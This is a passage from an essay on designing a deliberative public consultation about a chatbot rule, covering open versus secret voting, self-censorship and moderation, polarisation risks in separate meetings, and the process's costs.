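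Manin replies in *Open Voting in General Elections* that open voting would in practice put voters under the control of people who take an interest in them, such as relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who are no wiser and no less selfish than the voters themselves. It would also favour people with more resources, who can influence a vote more easily if they can see it. Manin discusses only mass elections, not small bodies. Strangers in a discussion group have no jobs or favours to withhold, so part of the argument does not apply to them, but those with higher status could still influence the others.

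Lever argues in *The Democratic Duties of Voters* that voters have duties to other people, but that these duties don't entitle other voters to hold them to account. Supporters of open voting tend to conflate the two. In a public input process, the company has the power to make the rule, so it has a stronger duty to explain itself than the participants do.

The design keeps some of what Brennan and Pettit want. Everyone has to write down a reason, other people read some of those reasons and can answer them, and nobody learns who wrote which. The research body checks identities so that a campaigner can't take part more than once, and a moderator reads the reasons before passing them on. The question should also ask participants which rule would be best for everyone who might use the chatbot, rather than which reply they would enjoy. Vermeule thinks combining open and secret votes works best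 for advisory judgements about a shared problem, and poorly for adding up personal preferences.

### When keeping quiet does no harm

Some restraint is good manners. A woman who thinks of assisted dying as murder might avoid that word after another member describes her own mother's death. She might wait to speak because she wants to think first, or keep her own diagnosis to herself because it is private. Braghieri acknowledges that the experiment on students measured a downside of self-censorship but not any benefits.

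An organiser who tried to eliminate silence would therefore do damage. A better test is whether the group heard the argument. The group loses very little if the woman still says, more gently, that helping someone to die is wrong, or if another member makes the case or it appears among the twelve written reasons. It does lose something if she drops the argument, even out of kindness, and nobody else makes it.

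Tone is hard to separate from opinion when the opinion itself offends. Some people will be insulted to hear assisted dying called murder, however politely, and others to hear it called a mercy. Moderators who remove one of these opinions for its tone should expect to have to remove the other. The table of removed statements would show whether they removed both.

### Harder views and higher costs

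The separate meetings could make people more extreme, as they did in Colorado. In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund weigh this risk against the protection such groups can offer people less equipped to face political disagreement. To limit the risk, the design groups people by how likely they are to defer, so most groups will contain several opinions, and gives each group a moderator and balanced materials.

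The design also measures the risk that meeting separately pushes participants towards one reply. Participants answer a few private questions after the preparatory meeting, and the organiser compares the 300 who met separately with the 300 who did not. If those who met separately moved further towards one reply, and stayed there after the mixed discussion, the organiser should report this.

The process is expensive. Paying 1,000 people $25 an hour for about six hours each would cost $150,000, before recruitment, moderators and analysis. Online discussion saves on travel and venues, but Gelauff and colleagues note that recruitment and coordination remain fixed costs. Processes of this size are rare. Only five of the 54 larger deliberations on the Stanford platform up to 2025 had more than 1,000 participants.

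An organiser with a smaller budget should drop the audience test before the private questionnaires. A deliberative poll of 300 people could detect only gaps of nearly 20 points or more, so the test would probably find nothing and might falsely reassure people. The test could instead run as a separate online survey with a larger sample and no discussion, though participants would have to imagine their audience. The separate meetings can also wait for a better-funded trial. Written first answers, a private final questionnaire and a check of the summary are useful in a process of any size, and together add perhaps an hour and a half per person.
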